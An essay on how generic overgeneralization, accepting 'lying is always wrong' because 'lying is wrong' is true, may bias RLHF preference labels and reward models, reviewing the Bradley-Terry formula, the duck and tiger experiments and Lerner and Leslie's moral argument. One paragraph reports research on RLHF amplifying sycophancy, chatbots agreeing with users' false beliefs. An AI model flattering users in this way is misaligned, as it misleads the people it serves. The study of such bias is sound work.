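# Biases in human preference labels on general moral statements in reward modelling

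## What a preference label on a moral statement records

Developers of AI chatbots train them in part on human judgements of what the chatbots write, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some answers state or apply moral norms, and everyday moral norms usually allow exceptions. Psychologists have found that people often accept the strict version of a general statement when only the looser version is true. If the people comparing answers do this with moral norms, the second model may learn to give higher scores to moral claims that contradict those same people's judgements of particular cases. Nobody appears to have measured this directly in training data, so the evidence for it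 comes from related research.

Suppose a user asks a language model, "Is it wrong to lie?", and it produces two answers. Answer A is that lying is always wrong. Answer B is that lying is wrong except to protect someone from violence or to keep a surprise party secret. A rater paid by the developer to compare answers reads both and picks one, and the record of her choice is a preference label.

"Lying is wrong" is a generic statement, meaning a general statement with no quantifier such as "all", "most" or "always", and it can be true despite exceptions. "Lying is always wrong" is a universal statement, so a single permissible lie makes it false. So B can include both the norm and a list of exceptions without contradiction, while A allows no exceptions.

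A generic statement can be true when it doesn't hold for most cases, and false when it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives several examples. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does, and they reject "humans are right-handed" although more than nine in ten humans are. "Books are paperbacks" is false but becomes true if one inserts "usually". So a rater who agrees that lying is wrong has not committed herself to any particular proportion of lies being wrong, whereas agreeing that it is always wrong commits her to all of them. Adults nonetheless tend to accept "all ducks lay eggs" while knowing that male ducks don't. Accepting a false universal statement because the corresponding generic statement is true is called generic overgeneralization.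 If moral principles are generics too, raters could slip from "wrong" to "always wrong" in the same way.

### Endorsing, judging and choosing

A rater can do several things with a norm, and it is easy to run them together.

She can endorse it as a statement. Someone shows her the sentence "lying is always wrong" and asks whether she agrees.

A rater can judge whether an output breaks a moral norm. For example, a woman who has fled a violent husband might ask a chatbot to draft a message telling him, falsely, that she has moved to another city. The draft plainly breaks the norm "do not lie", but a rater can record that and still think the chatbot was right to write it.

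Or she can choose between two outputs, which is what she does with A and B, and what a preference label records.

A rater's survey answer and preference label can differ in either direction. A rater who would reject "lying is always wrong" in a survey may still pick A because it is short and confident; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Another rater might agree with the statement in the survey but pick B because it would be more useful to the person asking. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that a reward model's single score combines honesty and helpfulness with tone, length, format, the rater's taste, and the influence of how the comparison was framed. The label also depends on which answers are being compared. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer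 is often only better than the alternative, not correct in itself. If both answers were absolutist, the rater would still have to pick one unless the interface allowed a tie.

A label for A is therefore fairly weak evidence that the rater believes what A states. The psychological experiments mostly concern endorsement, whereas reward models learn from choices. Applying the experimental findings to reward models therefore requires assuming that raters choose an answer partly because they accept its claim. That assumption seems plausible for a pair as closely matched as A and B, but much less plausible when the answers also differ in length, style or helpfulness.

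The label also leaves out how much the choice mattered to the rater. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example with invented values. One kind of output is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Another is worth 10, but she notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise puts it at 0. The second kind averages 4, yet she prefers the first in 60% of comparisons. Some interfaces ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but as Lambert notes, the researchers reduced the ratings to a plain win or loss before training. A rater who found A only slightly better and a rater who found B's exceptions outrageous would then produce the same label.

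### From labels to scores

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to score outputs. Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the two scores:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Write p for that probability, which over many raters is the share who prefer A. Dividing p by 1 − p cancels the denominator and leaves e^(r(A) − r(B)). Taking logarithms gives

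r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is zero if the split is even, positive if more than half prefer A, and negative if fewer than half do. The developer trains the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. With enough labels on a single pair, the fitted gap approaches the value in the formula. A real reward model shares its parameters across many pairs, so it only approximates each gap.

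The formula has no term for whether lying is ever permissible. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its predictions, so the scores have meaning only relative to each other. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, treat reward models as targets for optimization rather than accurate representations of human values. For the pair about lying, the target is the raters' split, whatever caused it.

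### Slips and leanings

Suppose that, after thinking through which particular lies they would allow, 30% of raters prefer A and 70% prefer B. Some of those who prefer A believe lying is never permissible, and others just like a short answer. These percentages are invented for illustration.

Now suppose careless raters reverse a random 10% of all labels. Of the 30% that should favour A, nine in ten still do, which is 27% of all labels. Of the 70% that should favour B, one in ten flips to A, which adds 7%. The observed share for A is therefore 34%.

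Alternatively, suppose nobody slips, but 40% of the raters who would prefer B on reflection overgeneralize. They would permit the lie to the violent husband, but they pick A because "always wrong" sounds right to them. That adds 28 percentage points to the original 30%, so the observed share for A is 58%.

| What the labels contain | Share preferring A | Gap, r(A) − r(B) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
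| Preferences on reflection | 0.30 | −0.85 | B |
| 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.34 | −0.66 | B |
| 40% of the other raters overgeneralize | 0.58 | +0.32 | A |

If a fraction e of labels flips at random, the gap between p and an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Here it shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, and its sign stays the same for any e below one half. Overgeneralization is a systematic error that moves labels only from B to A, so it can reverse the sign. In this example, that happens once about 29% of the raters who prefer B on reflection overgeneralize.

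Collecting more labels reduces sampling error but fixes neither problem. In the overgeneralizing case, the observed share would typically fall between 0.48 and 0.68 with 100 labels, so B could still win by chance. With 10,000 labels it would typically fall between 0.57 and 0.59, making the wrong result, a win for A, almost certain. In the careless case, the observed share converges to 0.34, and the gap stays too small however many labels the developer collects.

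Whether label noise averages out depends on the kind of noise. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for disagreement, and uses a split such as 30/70 to infer the size of the gap between two statements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this kind of noise, which left 33.6% of 300,000 labels different from their noiseless counterparts. The predicted scaling trend persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the paper hypothesizes that the noise averages out with additional samples. The careless flips in the example are added to this noise and do not average out. Because B starts with more labels, it loses more labels to flips than it gains, which moves its share towards one half.

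*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes much the same distinction. Deviations that are independent and centred on the true preference average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, even if every rater works independently. The paper gives the observed share as p + fδ, where f is the fraction of labels made under the distorting condition and δ is how far that condition moves the probability p. The proposed condition is stress and distress among raters, which the paper presents as a hypothesis with illustrative numbers rather than a measurement. The formula doesn't depend on the cause of the shift, so it would also apply to a shift caused by a misleading "always".

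Developers often check label quality by measuring how often raters agree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from early RLHF projects, between raters or between raters and researchers. Agreement does little to show label quality here. Two raters drawn at random from the example agree 58% of the time if everyone answers on reflection, and 51% of the time if 40% of the B-preferrers overgeneralize. If 80% of them overgeneralize, the labels are the worst of the three cases, yet agreement is highest, at 76%.

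The sign of the gap matters more than its size because it determines which answer the last stage of RLHF favours. In that stage, the developer trains the language model towards high scores while penalizing it for moving away from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the model starts out equally likely to produce either answer. Considering only these two answers, training on the reflective preferences lowers A's probability from 50% to about 16%. With random flips it falls less, to 21%, and with overgeneralizing raters it rises to 66%.

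Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general version for a different bias, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's false beliefs. They show that under light training pressure this behaviour grows when answers that display it score higher on average than those that don't, and they trace such score differences to bias in the raters' preferences. The size of the change also depends on the starting model, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs. They did not test moral statements, but their findings suggest that absolutist labels would do most damage where a language model already wavers between answers like A and answers like B.

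### Two standards of error

So far the example has treated the 40% as mistaken, and that needs defending. By what standard is a label for A an error?

One standard is external. Someone adopts a moral view on which certain lies are permissible, infers that A is false, and counts every label for A as a mistake, at least where the rater chose it for its claim. But the rater may reject that view, and there is no neutral authority to appeal to, whereas anyone who doubts that male ducks lay no eggs can look it up.

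The other standard is internal and concerns only whether the rater's verdicts on cases contradict the statement she accepted. Suppose she accepts A's claim and also says that the woman may send her husband the false message. She can't be right about both, because one exception makes a universal statement false. Seeing this requires no moral theory, so neither a strict nor a lenient moralist has grounds to object to the finding. That makes the internal standard the less contestable of the two.

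A contradiction shows that the rater must revise one of her judgments, but not which one. She might decide on reflection that the woman should not send the message, in which case the mistake was her verdict on the case, not her label for A. Philosophers call this kind of mutual adjustment between principles and cases reflective equilibrium. Preferences also drift with time and framing, as Lambert stresses, so what she would accept on reflection is not perfectly fixed. Still, the generic reading lets her resolve the conflict easily, by keeping both her verdict on the case and "lying is wrong" and giving up only the word "always". If she does this when someone points out the conflict, then by her own standards she should not have accepted A's claim.

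A rater who sincerely holds an absolute rule, by contrast, would tell the husband the truth or refuse to answer him, and she would say the same about every other case. Her verdicts agree with A, so her label contains no error by the internal standard, though her view may seem harsh to others. She belongs to the 30% in the worked example, and a correction that removed her label would replace her morality with someone else's.

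Her label is still identical to that of a rater who overgeneralized. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that, in general, when raters differ in type, pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the mix of types. If 58% of raters choose A, all of them could be sincere absolutists, or 30% of raters could prefer A on reflection while the other 28% would take the choice back once they thought of the woman and her husband. Distinguishing these possibilities requires asking the raters about specific cases as well.

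## Experiments on accepting "all ducks lay eggs"

The best evidence that people accept universal statements despite knowing of exceptions comes from sentences about ducks, tigers and cars, where the facts are easy to check and the answers don't reflect on anyone's morality.

The research began in 2002, when Hollander, Gelman and Star asked three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults questions in three forms, such as "do shoes have laces?" (the generic form), "do all shoes have laces?" and "do some shoes have laces?" The four-year-olds and adults answered the three forms differently. The three-year-olds answered all three the way the older groups answered the generic question. Yet they understood "all" when asked whether all the crayons were in the box, so their difficulty seemed to arise only when "all" covered a whole category. The adults in that study did not make this mistake, but Leslie,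 Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, suspected that adults would make it if tested on a wider range of sentences.

In an earlier small pilot, described in *Do ducks lay eggs?*, Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues tested 28 Princeton undergraduates. The students said yes to sentences like "all ducks lay eggs" 46% of the time, but to sentences like "all cars have radios" or "all ticks carry Lyme disease" only 7% of the time.

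### Four experiments

The contrast between ducks laying eggs and cars having radios was central. Laying eggs is a characteristic property of ducks, meaning that people think it follows from the nature of ducks, even though only mature females do it. Having a radio doesn't follow from the nature of cars, even though most cars have one.

In Experiment 1, Leslie and colleagues recruited 56 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person answered yes or no to 72 test sentences mixed with 60 filler sentences, and saw each property in only one form (with "some", with "all", or as a generic). The table gives the results for four kinds of sentence, and every "all" version in it is false.

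| Kind of property | Example | Accepted as a generic | Accepted with "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic, had by nearly all members | Tigers have stripes | 96% | 78% |
| Characteristic, had by a minority | Lions have manes | 85% | 51% |
| Common but not characteristic | Cars have radios | 82% | 13% |
| Rare but dangerous | Pit bulls maul children | 77% | 14% |

People accepted the generics in all four rows, but the last column is high only for characteristic properties, so people don't simply accept the universal whenever the generic is true. Leslie and colleagues suggest that they accept it for characteristic properties because doing so is usually harmless. A tiger without stripes is unusual, so "all tigers have stripes" is close enough for most purposes, whereas a shark that never attacks a swimmer is not unusual. The finding therefore applies to moral norms only if people treat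 wrongness as characteristic of lying, much as they treat stripes as characteristic of tigers.

The sentences about lions and ducks are better evidence than those about tigers. Many people may never have thought about albino tigers, but most know that lionesses have no manes. Of the 56 participants, 40 accepted more than 30% of these sentences, so the 51% did not come from a few careless people.

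Still, someone who agrees that all ducks lay eggs might mean something true, either that all kinds of duck do, including mallards and eiders, or that all mature females do. Experiment 2 tested both possibilities. In its first part, 27 new participants read an invented population size before each sentence, such as "there are 431 million ducks in the world", which was meant to make them think of every individual duck. Acceptance of the minority sentences fell from 51% to 30%, compared with 6% for sentences like "all cars have radios". Some of the original acceptance may therefore have come from these two readings, though Leslie and colleagues allow that the numbers may just have made people think more carefully.

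In the second part, 16 people judged the sentences and then paraphrased them. They accepted 48% of the minority universals. Only 1% of all the paraphrases mentioned subkinds and 1.6% mentioned a subset such as female ducks, and neither kind of paraphrase was associated with accepting more false universals. The most common change was dropping the quantifier, which turned 36% of the "all" sentences into generics.

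In Experiment 3, forty participants judged the usual sentences and also took a knowledge test. The test included false statements such as "male ducks lay eggs", which they rejected 84% of the time. Half the participants took the test before judging the universals and half after.

Participants who judged the universal statements first accepted 50% of the minority ones. On 40% of trials, they accepted the universal but then rejected the matching statement about males or females, accepting "all ducks lay eggs", for example, while knowing that drakes don't. On another 10%, they accepted the universal and also got the knowledge question wrong. The 40% figure is more useful because it counts only contradictions.

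Among those who took the knowledge test first, acceptance was 32%, made up of 19% contradictions and 13% ignorance. Thinking about the exceptions beforehand therefore roughly halved the contradictions. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, a later critical review by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, gives the fall as 51% to 19%, but that compares overall acceptance in Experiment 1 with contradictions alone in Experiment 3.

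Taking the knowledge test first also raised acceptance of sentences like "all tigers have stripes" from 70% to 90%. The test covered differences between males and females but not stripeless tigers. Leslie and colleagues think participants learned to spot the sentences about sex differences and compensated by being more lenient with the others. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Stockall and Katsos (2017), in *A New Look at the 'Generic Overgeneralisation' Effect*, find this unconvincing, partly because nobody had checked whether participants knew that stripeless tigers exist. Whatever the cause, reminding people of one kind of exception did not make them stricter about "all" in general.

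Of the four experiments, Experiment 4 is the closest to preference labelling. Forty participants saw a universal such as "all ducks lay eggs" next to a true alternative, either "only some ducks lay eggs" or "some ducks don't lay eggs". They marked which one they agreed with more on a six-point scale, with 6 at the universal's end and a midpoint of 3.5. The average was 3.56 for the minority sentences, 4.61 for sentences like the one about tigers, and 1.94 for sentences like the one about cars. Answers to the minority sentences clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so many people confidently preferred the false statement and many confidently rejected it, even though the average was near the midpoint.

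This result suggests that a rater may not notice the problem with "lying is always wrong" even when a better answer appears beside it. She might do better if that answer names its exceptions, because she would then have specific cases to think about, as in the knowledge test. The experiment didn't include alternatives of that kind, since "some ducks don't lay eggs" doesn't mention males.

### Time pressure, subsets and memory

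Paid data labellers often have reason to hurry. In *Generics Are a Cognitive Default*, Meyer, Gelman and Stilwell (2011) told half of their participants to answer as quickly as possible and the other half to take as long as they liked. The analysis covered 32 undergraduates, who judged sentences such as "dogs have four legs" and "all dogs have four legs". The second is false because some dogs have lost a leg.

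Under time pressure, participants judged 90% of the generics as expected but only 55% of the universals correctly. Without time pressure, they judged about 80% of the universals correctly. Time pressure therefore raised acceptance of the false universals from about 20% to 45%. It had no comparable effect on the generics, so the hurried participants were not just answering at random.

Jönsson and Hampton (2006), in *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy*, found a different sign that people don't take "all" at its word. They asked 21 students about pairs of sentences such as these:

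- All sofas have backrests.
- All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests.

If the broad statement is true, the narrow one must be too, because uncomfortable handmade sofas are sofas. Yet students said yes to 72% of the broad statements and only 51% of the narrow ones. When they said yes, they were also more confident about the broad statements (7.8 against 6.3 on a ten-point scale). Each student saw only one version of each pair, so these figures compare groups and don't show that any individual contradicted themselves. But Leslie and colleagues report that in a later study, where participants saw both versions side by side, they still judged the broader statement more likely to be true 46% of the time.

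Jönsson and Hampton's explanation is that people judge how well the property fits the description and don't think about which things belong to the class. A backrest is part of the idea of a sofa but has little to do with being uncomfortable and handmade, so adding those words weakens the fit. Hampton argues more broadly in *Thinking intuitively* that our knowledge of which kinds have which properties is fluent and plausible but can lead us into logical fallacies, because it is not knowledge about the individuals. On this view, a person could sincerely agree with a sweeping rule and then balk at the same rule applied to an awkward subset.

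People also forget the quantifier. In *Quantified Statements are Recalled as Generics*, Leslie and Gelman (2012) tested preschool children and adults. Four minutes after learning that "all cats sweat through their paws", participants were likely to report having heard that "cats sweat through their paws". They rarely recalled a generic statement as a quantified one.

Forgetting "all" matters more because people seem to draw strong conclusions from generics. Neufeld and colleagues describe an experiment on this by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), which used invented animals. Some participants learned what percentage of "lorches" had purple feathers and judged whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. Others were told only that lorches have purple feathers and estimated the percentage. The first group accepted the generic at an average of about 69%, while the second group's average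 estimate was about 96%. For "most lorches" the two figures were almost the same, 77% and 78%. A reader who sees only the generic may therefore believe something close to the "all" statement.

Later studies weaken the claim that generics are unusual in having a gap between the percentage at which people accept them and the percentage people infer from them. Cimpian and colleagues averaged all the percentages at which people said yes, which doesn't measure the lowest percentage they would accept. "At least one rhino has four legs" is true at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so this method would give 50% for a statement that needs only one rhino. In studies from 2023 and 2024, Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal instead had participants mark the minimum on a continuous scale. They found a gap between acceptance and inference for "most", "some", "typically" and "usually" as well as for generics. Replacing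 a generic with "usually" would therefore not necessarily remove the gap.

### How the error might arise

Leslie and colleagues explain their results by hypothesizing that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing. Children produce and understand generics early, and no known language has a special word that marks a statement as generic. On this hypothesis, people have to override the default to process quantifiers such as "all", and they sometimes fail to.

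Combined with what the other researchers say about counterexamples, the hypothesis suggests the following sequence when someone reads "all ducks lay eggs":

1. She consults what she already thinks about the generic, "ducks lay eggs", which she can do quickly.
2. Because the generic seems true, she feels inclined to say yes.
3. If she takes "all" seriously, she looks for a duck that doesn't lay eggs.
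4. If she thinks of a drake, she says no. If nothing comes to mind before she runs out of time or stops looking, she says yes.

The response times in Meyer, Gelman and Stilwell's experiment fit the third step. Under time pressure, people took 1,066 milliseconds to reject sentences like "all dogs have four legs", against 951 for sentences like "all squirrels have beaks", which are false of every member of the category. They may have spent the extra time thinking of a three-legged dog. For sentences the researchers expected people to accept, like "all giraffes have long necks", hurried participants took 126 milliseconds longer to accept the "all" version than the generic one, and participants with unlimited time took 414 milliseconds longer. The larger gap would make sense if people keep looking for a short-necked giraffe for as long as they have time. Meyer and colleagues offer this explanation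 as speculation, since one can't tell from response times what someone was looking for.

Two explanations differ on where the sequence usually goes wrong. Khemlani and colleagues thought that the counterexamples might not come to mind. Alternatively, people may never look for them, because they have answered the easier generic question and moved on. Someone who has just rejected "male ducks lay eggs" in Experiment 3's knowledge test should easily think of male ducks, so if failed recall were the whole problem, the test should have eliminated the contradictions. It eliminated about half, so recall seems to matter a good deal, but something else must explain the rest.

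Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues doubt that mental effort is the explanation. If people fall back on the generic when a task is demanding, they should do so rarely when it is easy. Experiment 1 was easy, since participants read sentences of a few words at their own computers with no time limit, yet they accepted 78% of the false universals about tigers and the like. The researchers compare this with a 1991 experiment by King and Just, in which people read much more complicated sentences while holding extra words in memory. Among readers with good working memory, the extra load lowered comprehension by only 10%, and only for the harder sentences.

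This is a serious objection to the claim about effort, although the comparison across experiments is loose. The unhurried participants in Meyer and colleagues' study accepted only about 20% of the false universals, far fewer than in Experiment 1. This is possibly because they saw the "all" sentences together in a block, which may have drawn attention to the word, while Leslie and colleagues mixed the forms. A better test would vary people's mental load and keep everything else fixed. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues knew of only one experiment that had varied the demands of the task, Meyer and colleagues' use of time pressure. Even supporters of the hypothesis have left much of the mechanism open, and *How are Generics Defaults?* (2026) still describes how generics act as defaults as an underexplored question.

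### Were the participants wrong?

Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues think that people who accept "all ducks lay eggs" usually aren't making a processing error. They offer four explanations, which can work together.

The first explanation is ignorance, including temporary ignorance. A person may know that drakes don't lay eggs but not think of it at that moment. Its proponents accept that ignorance can't explain everything, since about 30% of people's answers were still yes after the knowledge test, but they note that reminding people lowered acceptance by 18 percentage points. For tigers and the other majority cases, participants may simply not have known the exceptions, because the experiments never tested whether they did.

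Another possibility is that people read "all ducks" as "all kinds of duck". This would explain why they rejected sentences such as "all clocks are round" and "all pit bulls maul children", since clocks and pit bulls have no obvious subspecies. The paraphrases count against this reading, but Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues reply that people often follow rules they can't report, so a person might have been thinking of kinds without saying so later. Khemlani and colleagues had argued against the reading on the grounds that their participants probably didn't know what kinds of peacock there are, and that "all lions claw people" doesn't sound true even though lions also come in kinds.

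The third explanation is that people use "all" loosely. Someone who says she left all her clothes behind usually means nearly all of them. This explains the tiger case well, since nearly all tigers have stripes, but it explains the duck case poorly, because "nearly all ducks lay eggs" is also false. A related suggestion that fits ducks better is that "all" can apply to a group collectively, as in "all the girls built a raft", where there may be only one raft. Ducks as a group do lay eggs. Leslie and colleagues didn't test either of these uses.

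The strongest rival explanation is that people silently restrict the domain of "all". If someone says that there was rhubarb pie for dessert and everyone developed a rash, "everyone" means the people who ate the pie. Listeners constantly make such restrictions, charitably choosing a domain that makes the speaker's statement true. So a person hearing "all ducks lay eggs" might take it to be about the ducks that can lay eggs. Telling her that there are 431 million ducks wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues suggest that it might even make her think as she would in a biology class, where the speaker would obviously mean the females.

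The four experiments do exclude some explanations, mostly as complete accounts of the effect:

| Experiment | Minority universals accepted | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1: sentences alone | 51% | A general habit of saying yes |
| 2, first part: population sizes | 30% | Subkinds and restricted domains as the whole cause, provided the numbers blocked those readings |
| 2, second part: paraphrases | 48% | Subkind and restricted readings that people were able to report |
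| 3: knowledge test first | 32% | Ignorance as the whole cause |
| 4: true alternative alongside | Not a yes/no task | Guessing, and the absence of a correct option |

Neufeld and colleagues point out that these controls were applied one at a time, so the rival explanations together might still account for the whole effect. The figures partly support this. The population-size control lowered acceptance by 21 percentage points and the knowledge test lowered it by 18. If the two reductions added up, acceptance would drop from 51% to about 12%, roughly the level for "all cars have radios" in Experiment 1. The reductions probably overlap, since both controls may work partly by making people more careful, but an experiment would need to use both at once to settle this.

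In a more direct test of domain restriction, participants read about a zoo with three tigers. In one version all three are white because of a recessive gene, in another they have black and orange coats, and in a third the text doesn't mention their colour. The participants then judge "all tigers have stripes", "all the tigers have stripes" or "each tiger has stripes". If people replace universals with generics, the wording of the universal should make little difference. If they restrict the domain, then after reading about the white tigers they should reject "all the tigers have stripes", which has to be about those three, and be more willing to accept "all tigers have stripes", which doesn't have to be about them. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Stockall and colleagues carried out experiments along these lines in several languages in 2019. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the error rates differed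 between the wordings as domain restriction predicts.

This is good evidence that people don't ignore quantifiers altogether. It is less decisive about "all ducks lay eggs", because both accounts predict that people will often accept the plain "all" sentence. A defender of the default hypothesis could also reply that "all the tigers" refers to three particular animals, not a whole category, and that even three-year-olds could handle "all" when it referred to crayons in a box.

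*Genericity, exceptions and domain restriction*, by Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and Stockall, reports an earlier timed experiment in which people were slow to judge "ducks lay eggs" after a passage about particular male ducks, much as they were with "all ducks lay eggs". This suggests that judging the generic is not always quick and automatic. The later paper calls the experiment a pilot and its results inconclusive.

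Neufeld and colleagues conclude that researchers should refine the default hypothesis rather than abandon it. The work they cite as relevant to the alternatives includes Castroviejo and colleagues (2023), who studied how three age groups of Spanish speakers interpret generics and universals. They also note that most of the evidence concerns the word "all", which linguists have reason to think is unusual. Moral claims often use "always" or "never", and people may not treat those words the same way as "all".

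Suppose the critics are right and a rater who prefers "lying is always wrong" is silently restricting it to ordinary lies. She doesn't contradict herself when she allows the lie to the violent husband, so she has made no mistake by the internal standard. But she has still labelled the answer with "always" in it as the better one. The explanation affects how a developer might fix the problem. A reminder of the exceptions could help a rater who hadn't thought of them, but a rater who had already set them aside would need to be asked which lies she took the sentence to cover.

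## Whether the same error affects "lying is always wrong"

Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that people do treat wrongness as characteristic of lying, and so overgeneralize about morality as they do about ducks. They are responding to generalists in moral philosophy, who think that when a principle that seems obviously true conflicts with an equally firm judgement about a particular case, we should usually keep the principle. Lerner and Leslie reply that moral principles often seem obvious because people mistake a universal statement for a true generic.

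The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a property is characteristic of a kind, people often accept a false universal statement because the matching generic statement is true.
2. People take wrongness to be characteristic of kinds of act such as lying.
3. So one should expect people to accept false moral universals, such as "lying is always wrong", because the matching generics are true.

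The first premise rests on the duck and tiger experiments. The argument also assumes that "lying is always wrong" is false, and Lerner and Leslie give the usual example of lying to a would-be murderer about where his victim is. The internal standard of error requires only the weaker assumption that the rater herself would permit some lie.

Lerner and Leslie add that if generics are the mind's default way of generalizing, the moral principles children learn are almost certainly generics, and that there is little evidence that adults later replace them with universals. A principle that seems like a platitude to an adult would then be a generic, even if she takes it for something stricter. This point depends on the default hypothesis, which critics dispute, but the numbered argument can be used to predict what people will say without this point.

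### Is wrongness like stripes?

The second premise is new. Lerner and Leslie count a property as characteristic of a kind if people think the nature of the kind explains it. Nearly everyone thinks an act is wrong because of the sort of act it is, so wrongness can count as characteristic of lying even though lying doesn't cause its own wrongness in the way that a tiger's biology causes its stripes.

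Lerner and Leslie support this by writing sentences about lying with some wordings borrowed from the psychologist Sandeep Prasada and colleagues, who found that people accept sentences worded this way more readily when the property is characteristic.

| Accepted more readily | Accepted less readily | Moral version |
|---|---|---|
| Tigers, by virtue of being tigers, have stripes | Cars, by virtue of being cars, have radios | Acts of lying, by virtue of being acts of lying, are wrong |
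| Having stripes is one aspect of being a tiger | Having a radio is one aspect of being a car | Being wrong is one aspect of being an act of lying |
| Tigers are supposed to have stripes | Cars are supposed to have radios | Acts of lying are supposed to be wrong |

Another test uses explanations. "Because it is a tiger" is a good answer to why something has stripes, but "because it is a car" is a poor answer to why something has a radio. "Because it is an act of lying" seems a good answer to why something was wrong. For contrast, Lerner and Leslie try the same sentences with grading papers, which is often boring but apparently not by nature, and the sentences sound worse.

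Lerner and Leslie relied on their own sense of whether the moral sentences sounded right. They acknowledge that a full investigation would test such sentences on participants, as Prasada and colleagues did with sentences about tigers and cars. Most of the sentences sound right, though "acts of lying are supposed to be wrong" is a weak test because it can mean just that people say lying is wrong. The explanation test may also depend on the example. If a lie cost someone his savings, people might say it was wrong because of the loss, not because it was a lie.

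The best evidence for the second premise comes from an experiment by Jay Van Bavel and colleagues (2012). As Lerner and Leslie describe it, participants imagined doing things such as adopting a child, eating fast food or carrying a concealed knife. Sometimes they rated whether the action would be morally good or bad, and sometimes whether it would be good or bad in practical terms or for their own pleasure. Then they said whether everybody should have to do it, or nobody should be allowed to, "without exception".

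The moral ratings were more closely tied to these second answers. Someone who thought an action morally bad was more likely to want it prohibited for everyone than someone who thought it equally bad for practical reasons. Participants also answered the question about everyone faster after a moral rating. Both results held when the same people rated the same action in both ways.

This suggests that moral judgements of a single act generalize easily, and the words "without exception" bring the question close to a universal statement. But people can want a prohibition without exceptions because exceptions are hard to police, and still think that some violations would be harmless, as many do about speed limits. A participant who wanted to prohibit concealed knives without exception may have meant it literally. Showing that she overgeneralized would also require evidence that she would allow an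 undercover police officer to carry one.

So Lerner and Leslie infer, but do not test, that people overgeneralize about morality. A direct test would be easy to design. Participants would judge "lying is always wrong" and then say whether particular lies were wrong, such as the one to the violent husband. Half would do this in the reverse order. The number who accepted the universal statement but also permitted a lie would correspond to the number who accepted "all ducks lay eggs" despite knowing that male ducks don't. The test would also need a moral counterpart to "all cars have radios", perhaps "lying is always stressful", since stress is common among liars but doesn't seem to be part of what lying is. If people accepted this as readily as "lying is always wrong", characteristic properties would not be the explanation.

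### Objections to the argument

When someone describes a lie that seems harmless, people don't immediately give up "lying is always wrong" the way they give up "all tigers have stripes" when they see a tiger without any. People may therefore be drawn to moral universals for some other reason.

Lerner and Leslie answer that people also keep believing non-moral universals. Some participants accepted the false universals even after the knowledge test about drakes and lionesses. In another study, Leslie and Gelman showed four-year-olds a picture of eight invented animals called gorps, six with curly hair and two without, and had the children point to each one. The children said yes on 21% of trials when asked whether all of *these* gorps had curly hair, but on 51% when asked whether all gorps did, with the two exceptions still in front of them. Adults in that study did not make the error. But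 Lerner and Leslie quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who says that a principle of early set theory still seems right to most people who know it leads to paradoxes.

This shows that someone who holds on to a universal claim may be overgeneralizing, but not that overgeneralizing is the reason they hold on to it. A sincere absolutist would keep the claim just as firmly, and would differ from someone who overgeneralizes only in what she said about the supposedly harmless lie.

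Another objection comes from philosophers who think some moral principles are self-evident, meaning that a person can be justified in believing them simply by understanding them properly. They can argue that someone who has considered every apparent exception to a principle and still finds it compelling surely understands it, and so is justified in believing it.

Lerner and Leslie reply that her belief has to result from her understanding. Thinking about exceptions tends to make universals less attractive, so any attraction that survives was probably there beforehand and comes from the generic. They also discuss Jeff McMahan's view that understanding a principle requires knowing what it implies in particular cases. They can accept this view because it makes verdicts on cases part of the evidence for the principle, which doesn't help generalists.

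The reply seems weaker for morality than it would be for ducks. Thinking carefully about drakes won't show that they lay eggs. But someone who thinks carefully about tempting lies may come to see that each would have betrayed somebody, and so become more convinced that lying is always wrong. Her conviction would then come from the cases she considered. The experiments on animals can't show how often this happens.

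Lerner and Leslie point out that two reasons some people give for treating morality as special, that it consists of rules and that people can know moral truths without observation, would not show how people evaluate the word "always", even if true. Ethics could be based on a true rule with no exceptions, and people could still accept a false one because it resembled a true generic.

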